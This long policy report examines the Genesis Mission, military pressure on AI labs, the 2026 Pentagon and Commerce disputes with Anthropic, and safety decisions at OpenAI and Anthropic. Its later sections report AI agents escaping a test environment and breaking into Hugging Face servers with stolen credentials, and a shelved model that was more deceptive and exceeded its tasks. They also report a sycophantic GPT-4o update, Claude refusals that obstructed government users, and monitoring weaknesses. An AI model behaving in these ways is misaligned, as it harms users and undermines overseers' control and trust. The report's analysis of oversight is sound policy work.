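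It is too early for many scientific results from the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects from its March call in July 2026, and the total had reached 297 by October, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). In June, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced one of the first finished products, a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. According to NNSA (2026), engineers designed it with AI, built it partly by 3D printing, and flew it sooner and more cheaply than usual.

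### How many of the goals are about safety?

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 challenges, from fusion power to cheaper buildings, but none is research on making AI safe. Eight belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Some of these are defensive, such as tracing smuggled nuclear material, but the goal of one is to deliver new weapons systems "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost".

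Several NNSA challenges make safety a condition for using AI, calling for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), audit logs and human approval. These precautions are sensible, but they would not show whether a frontier model behaves well only when it detects a test. Another challenge would have language models automate safety analyses at hazardous nuclear sites, where the department considers existing rules too slow for the "urgency" of its production mission.

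In July, the White House published a second list, of 18 challenges, in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Again, none is on AI safety. Three name the NNSA, including one to speed up the design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The NNSA's share fell to about 17% as health and transport agencies joined. These are shares of goals, though, and the government has not published a spending breakdown showing how much goes to weapons or to safety.

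The omission is awkward because automated laboratories and biological models can create new dangers. The Institute for Law & AI saw the order as a chance to modernise oversight of "dual-use" research, which can help produce both medicines and weapons.

### Frontier models on classified networks

The weapons laboratories were using companies' frontier models before the Genesis Mission began. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, moved to a classified network in 2025. That August it started running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at all the NNSA laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon Web Services, for "born secret" nuclear data classified up to the Secret level.

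The laboratories describe the purpose of this work only in general terms, such as accelerating national security research. Outsiders cannot tell how often o3 makes mistakes there or what the staff do about them.

### How a lab could drift towards defence

Four pressures, acting in sequence, could push a lab towards becoming a military contractor without any minister ordering it, though the evidence for them is uneven. Strategic Computing and the Genesis Mission can show the direction of the pressure but not how well a safety lab would resist it, because neither started as a safety project.

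**Defence has more money than the science agencies.** The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which lobbies for the Energy Department's Office of Science, wants $10 billion for that office in 2028, $1.6 billion more than the office received in 2026. One percent of the defence bill would cover the office's current budget. A safety lab that needed another billion dollars for chips would find it easier to get from the Pentagon than from a science agency.

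It is less clear that defence money is more secure. The military ran on stopgap funding for the whole of the 2025 financial year, which had never happened before, and the NNSA sent home about 1,400 staff during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. Strategic Computing lasted ten years, but Schwartz's cuts show that a defence agency can abandon AI researchers too.

**Competition with a foreign rival makes AI capability urgent.** Strategic Computing's supporters cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build intelligent computers. Trump's order begins its case for Genesis with "a race for global technology dominance". Gil said the one thing the mission did not have the luxury of was time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Under this pressure, a director who wants six more months to test a model has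 to justify the delay when a rival could use that time to get ahead.

The rival may also be less of a threat than it looks. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its most ambitious goals. It is hard to know how much either race changed researchers' decisions, because officials also use races to justify work they already wanted to do.

**Managers describe their work in terms that win money.** Strategic Computing is the clearest example. According to Roland and Shiman, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up general computing technology. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on military applications because he expected Congress to want them. The vehicle, pilot's assistant and battle system then became goals the researchers had to meet.

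The language around Genesis is similar. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said his department's contribution would "support the American warfighter", while the Energy Sciences Coalition argues for physics and chemistry partly by warning that strategic competitors want to dominate new technologies. But a scientist can mention military uses in a grant application without changing the experiment. Nobody has published a comparison of Genesis proposals with the work that followed, so there is no good evidence of how often this language changes the research.

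**Cleared staff and secure buildings make the change hard to undo.** Once a lab has paid for a classified computer and waited months for its researchers to get clearances, it has a reason to look for more classified work. Colleagues without clearance cannot help with that work or check it. Venado, for example, became unavailable to researchers without clearance when it moved to a classified network.

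Strategic Computing offers much less support, because DARPA funded a lot of unclassified work at universities and companies. Genesis also still has a large civilian side after one year. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects announced in July, and the biggest award is $60 million for nuclear energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that even Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

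### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

Trump's order compares Genesis to the wartime Manhattan Project, but an earlier proposal resembled that project much more closely. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at almost any mental task. Leading AI companies would get multi-year government contracts, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

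Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take control of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He argued that this would be safer because only a state could protect the most advanced models from foreign spies, and a country with a secure lead could use some of that lead to make the models safe.

The argument depends on leaders being willing to slow down once they are ahead. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging example. The government started it mainly out of fear of a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. Work continued, and the government used the bombs against Japan.

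Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival such as China might sabotage the data centres or threaten war if it believed that an American project was about to give the United States overwhelming power. Such a project would also be hard to hide, since satellites can see enormous data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligent AI is also a reason not to, because AI powerful enough to give one country a decisive military advantage is also powerful enough to make losing control of it catastrophic.

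A public safety lab would not have to be part of a race. But a government that had just paid for the country's best models and engineers might use the lab to join one during a crisis, since converting it would be faster than building a new one.

### Why defence agencies might want safe AI

Militaries have strong reasons to care whether their systems work. A drone that mistakes an ambulance for a tank is useless to a commander and deadly to the people in the ambulance. Defence agencies can also afford to fund research that has no immediate customer.

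DARPA has funded some useful work of this kind. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, studied how models could explain their decisions in ways people could understand. Another programme, on high-assurance software, used mathematical proofs to protect critical parts of an unmanned helicopter's computer. Professional hackers who were given access to one part of the system could not break into the rest. In 2025 Anthropic announced a filter, developed with the NNSA, that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. A company could hardly have built it alone, because knowledge of which questions are dangerous is secret.

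These examples are good evidence that defence money can pay for safety research, but they also show that the sponsor decides whose safety counts. A missile that always hits its operator's chosen target is reliable, but it is not safe for the people at the target. A military buyer may also want fewer restrictions on a reliable model, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. A safety lab could take defence money for shared problems such as reliability and security, but it would need other funders for research that its military sponsor might not want to succeed.

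### Answers to the five questions

The Mansfield Amendment and later DARPA directors pushed AI research towards military uses. The Genesis Mission has directed money to applied science and weapons work, but there is no public evidence that it cancelled AI safety research to do so.

Changes of direction took effect quickly. DARPA had to apply Mansfield's test within the same financial year, and the Energy Department announced its first Genesis awards less than three weeks after Trump's order.

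The public can see the mission's goals and the names of many projects, but not how models perform in classified work or how the laboratories divide computing time between weapons and civilian science.

Congress relaxed the Mansfield Amendment after a year, but DARPA continued to require that the research it funded be relevant to defence. No one has reversed the Genesis Mission, and safety research could be added to its goals through the annual review, without a new law.

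The Mansfield Amendment was a statute, while Strategic Computing began as an agency plan that Congress funded year by year. The Genesis Mission is based on an executive order. Gil wants a bipartisan law to protect it from future political changes, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Such a law would give Congress a chance to make safety part of the mission's purpose.

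## The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026

The US government funds Anthropic only as a customer. In 2026 it nevertheless tried to cut the company off from much of its business, and for 18 days it kept Anthropic's two most capable models off the market. Politicians can clearly put pressure on a private lab, but Anthropic had ways to resist that a public lab might lack.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

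American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, about what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in two days.

Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its terms for the public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

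In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to either declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security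 requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and wrote that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts, from renting Anthropic the computers it needs to train its models.

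Agencies started to comply the same day, including some with no military role, such as the housing finance regulator. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic develop its filter for nuclear weapons questions, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. It is unclear whether any of that work was about safety. The dispute may also be why Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the directorship of the federal testing centre in April.

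### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company filed two lawsuits on 9 March because one of those laws, from 2018, sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | 2010 defence law | 2018 procurement law |
| --- | --- | --- |
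| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can keep a supplier out of | National security systems | The department's information technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Court | Northern California, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that temporarily blocked the 2010-law designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude through its normal procedures. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

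In her final judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin found very little evidence for the government's case, which rested entirely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract. Michael finished the memo on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government did not dispute this.

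The government then dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was a lack of trust, which Michael's memo attributed partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for protected speech. The private negotiations had stayed polite, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

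Lin also ruled that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the ban, and the Pentagon had not told Congress which milder measures it had considered, although the law requires this. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected one of the company's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

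The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

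In the final ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that these refusals had obstructed government users more than once. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

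Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety but found that the campaigning had not caused the exclusion. In a passage quoted by Reason, he pointed out that Anthropic had argued for such limits since its founding and the Pentagon had kept buying from it. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published an essay on AI weapons in January. The Pentagon excluded the company only when it refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because the post also complained about that refusal.

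Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the free-speech question. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

The rulings conflict less than they seem. Katsas and Rao judged only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin also judged the two broader bans. The 2018 law's phrase "any person" is also easier to apply to an American company than the 2010 law's "adversary". But the courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. The majority's explanation is plausible for the exclusion alone, while Lin's fits the whole episode better, because a buyer who just wants different contract terms has no reason to forbid other companies from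 doing unrelated business with the seller.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

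For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts, while civilian agencies can use it.

### The government's case

A military plans around its equipment, and Anthropic might add new limits at a bad time. Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, but that only partly answers this worry. Katsas observed at the May hearing that the military would soon need newer models, which Anthropic would train as it saw fit. The government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". No commander would want to call Anthropic during a missile attack, but Michael testified that Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits.

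The government also made a democratic argument. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Unlike Amodei, a president who misuses AI can be voted out. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's similar view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin's judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

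These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but poor ones for making a housing regulator delete Claude or threatening every military contractor that uses it. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to switch, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. In court, the government backed away from the broadest reading of its orders. The Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

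The democratic argument is also weaker for secret uses. Voters can't punish officials for a surveillance programme they have never heard of, and requiring uses to be "lawful" offers limited protection if Amodei is right that the law has fallen behind the technology. Congress could update the law, which would be more democratic than leaving the decision to either Hegseth or Amodei.

Anthropic's refusal may not have stopped the military from doing anything. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

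### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The Pentagon dispute mostly concerned the government's own purchases. In June the Commerce Department interfered with what Anthropic could offer everyone else.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June according to Rasser, or on 1 July according to other accounts.

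The order followed a scramble of about 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter did not describe the security concern in any detail, so it is hard to know whether the order was proportionate. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models, so officials had good reason to have its findings checked independently. Rasser could not establish whether anyone had checked them.

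The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser points out that a model on an American server never leaves the country when someone abroad sends it a question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had no authority to issue the order.

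Some people would call the order retaliation, given the hostility of the previous months. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but his argument does not depend on it. He argues that even if the security finding was correct, the government had no trusted process for checking it and no remedy milder than an emergency shutdown. He wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture. A public safety lab could do some of that agency's technical work, but doing so would draw the lab into disputes between companies and the White House.

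### A licence in all but name?

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order disclaims any compulsory licence, but Conner argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. He cites the June shutdown and OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Officials also began to influence who could use the models. Anthropic had been choosing which organisations got access to Mythos for defensive security work, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. In July, CNBC reported that the government now had to approve these lists of partners. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

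A company can't easily refuse a request from an official who can shut down its best model with a letter. The June order probably made every later request harder to refuse, including the September request to keep new models from British testers. The companies may also have agreed with some of the requests, since they don't want criminals to misuse their models either.

In one respect, the arrangement is worse for companies than real licensing. Under a normal licensing law, applicants can find out which products are covered, what standard they must meet and how to appeal. Conner lists basic questions that the unpublished testing framework leaves open, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

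### Refusing, suing and finding other customers

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business but kept its two limits. It kept them because it could refuse the demand, challenge the punishment in court and live on other income. A public lab would probably be less able to do all three.

Anthropic was refusing a customer, but the director of a government lab would be refusing an employer, who could appoint a more cooperative director the same week. Hegseth's democratic argument would also be much stronger against a government lab, because it is hard to explain why a lab that taxpayers own should deny its work to their elected government. The best answer would be a law, such as a ban on autonomous weapons work in the lab's founding statute. The director could then cite the legislature's decision, and a minister would have to persuade lawmakers to change it. The ban would be firmer than Anthropic's contract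 terms, but its supporters would have to win the argument for it before the lab existed.

Anthropic won a court injunction within a month of Trump's order. A lab inside a government department could not realistically sue the president. A university or company that ran the lab under contract would have a better chance, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that government contractors keep some free-speech rights. But courts balance those rights against the government's needs as a customer, and the contractor might concede a dispute rather than risk the contract. Judge Lin did not apply this test, which is more lenient toward the government, mainly because the actions against Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract. A minister who quietly declined to renew the lab's contract would be in a stronger legal position.

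**Other income.** Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement because most of its revenue comes from elsewhere. The broader bans were more dangerous. Anthropic told the court that they could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and over a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Income from other customers probably would not have been enough to protect Anthropic if the courts had let Hegseth cut off its access to rented computers. A public lab with one funder would be that vulnerable from the beginning.

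Anthropic's technology also gave it leverage. The company announced in April that it would share its Mythos model for defensive security work. Senior White House officials were soon discussing how to collaborate, while government lawyers still defended the ban. The National Security Agency reportedly started using the model. A public lab at the frontier might get the same protection from being useful, but a lab a year behind would not.

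A public lab would have an advantage in a case like the June shutdown, because it could cut off outside users without losing revenue, and its government owner could fix a security problem without an export order. But a rule against giving "foreign persons" access would hurt the lab's research if many of its scientists were foreign. A laboratory modelled on CERN, with staff from many countries, might be unable to let most of them use its own model.

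The Pentagon's demand might also have stayed secret at a public lab. Hegseth publicly threatened Anthropic because he could not give it orders. If he had controlled the lab, he could have removed the two limits with an internal memo, and no court would have published the emails.

### Answers to the five questions

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and temporarily withdrew two models. There is no public evidence that it dropped either limit or changed its research to satisfy officials. The damage may extend beyond Anthropic. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the punishment could discourage people in the field from discussing AI's risks openly.

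Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday and left the company no time to prepare its customers.

Outsiders could follow the Pentagon dispute unusually well through social media posts, court rulings and Michael's emails. The public learned of the June letter because Bloomberg obtained it. The testing framework is still secret.

Lin blocked the two broader bans after 27 days, and Commerce let Fable 5 return after 18 days. The Pentagon has excluded Claude under the 2018 law for nine months.

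The designations were formal acts under published laws, although Hegseth announced the result before his staff had written down the reasons. Lutnick also cited a statute, but it probably does not cover access to a model on an American server. The government's control over Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists is informal, which makes it hard for a company to challenge because there is no official rule.

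## What product pressure has done to private AI labs

Anthropic kept its two limits on military use when the Pentagon threatened it in February 2026. That same month, it dropped an older promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models, and partly blamed competitors. A commercial motive can be hard to establish because a decision that pleases customers may also be a good one.

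### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

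An invented example shows how a company could end up with a flattering model that nobody there wanted. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.65.

Before the launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically mention sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer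 who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers' judgement.

User approval affected both the training of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update and the decision to release it, which makes the update a clear example of product pressure. The evidence doesn't show that anyone was thinking about revenue or a rival. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A charity that wanted people to like its chatbot could make the same mistake, and so could a public lab if ministers judged it by its popularity. A lab that didn't offer a chatbot to the public would have no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users.

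OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even when user tests look good.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

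Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic also thought the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

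The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic mentioned competitors to journalists, though not in its own summary of its reasons. Firstpost reports that a statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is much better evidence of product pressure than in the GPT-4o case, because the company itself said that competition had affected a safety policy.

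*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the policy change in a list of nine complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the list and Dario Amodei's reply. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive.

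Amodei's main argument is that a careful company has far more influence on the rest of the industry if it is at the frontier. He may be right, but it is hard to see what evidence would prove him wrong, and the argument could justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic competitive.

Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Nobody has publicly identified a training run that the old promise would have stopped, but a company that can replace a requirement with a goal has less reason to finish its safeguards on time. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

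### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

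In October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no details.

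The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

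Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI needs confidentiality rules, but a company can enforce them more strictly when the information is embarrassing. The only evidence of a commercial motive is the researchers' interpretation, and outsiders have not seen the investigation's findings. As with Alvin Weinberg's removal from Oak Ridge, the reason remains disputed.

METR's report was already public when the three researchers were fired, so the firings are more likely to damage the next investigation. An employee who gets a call from an outside evaluator now has to guess which answers could get them fired. The researchers warned that communications about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

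### Decisions that cost OpenAI money

OpenAI also slowed its work after the Hugging Face break-in. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the new safeguards require 20% more computing during development.

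OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

During that pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

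These decisions are hard to explain if product pressure always determines what labs do. OpenAI gave up a launch, and it says the autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

The two pauses are still weaker evidence than they look. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so in this case customers and safety researchers wanted the same thing. Both pauses followed security failures, and a company whose software has just broken into someone else's servers has legal reasons to be careful. The August pause was also short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after warning that Astra might reach the Critical level. Demand was by then so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200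 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A training pause costs less when paying customers can use the idle chips, although there is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI.

The heads of both companies now want common rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs, and OpenAI argues that a lab can fall behind if it holds back alone. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay, in September. Their argument is partly an excuse, but it is also an admission that competition limits how much safety each company is willing to pay for on its own.

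### What outside assessors found

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and request delays.

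Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. These are fair objections, but METR's reviews have not been especially gentle.

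On 20 October, METR published one of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It covers Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic made no redactions.

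Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's conclusion could therefore stop being true as its models improve, without the company noticing.

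METR also found that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker when examples missing from the public report were included. Readers of that report therefore got too favourable an impression of the monitoring, whether or not Anthropic intended this.

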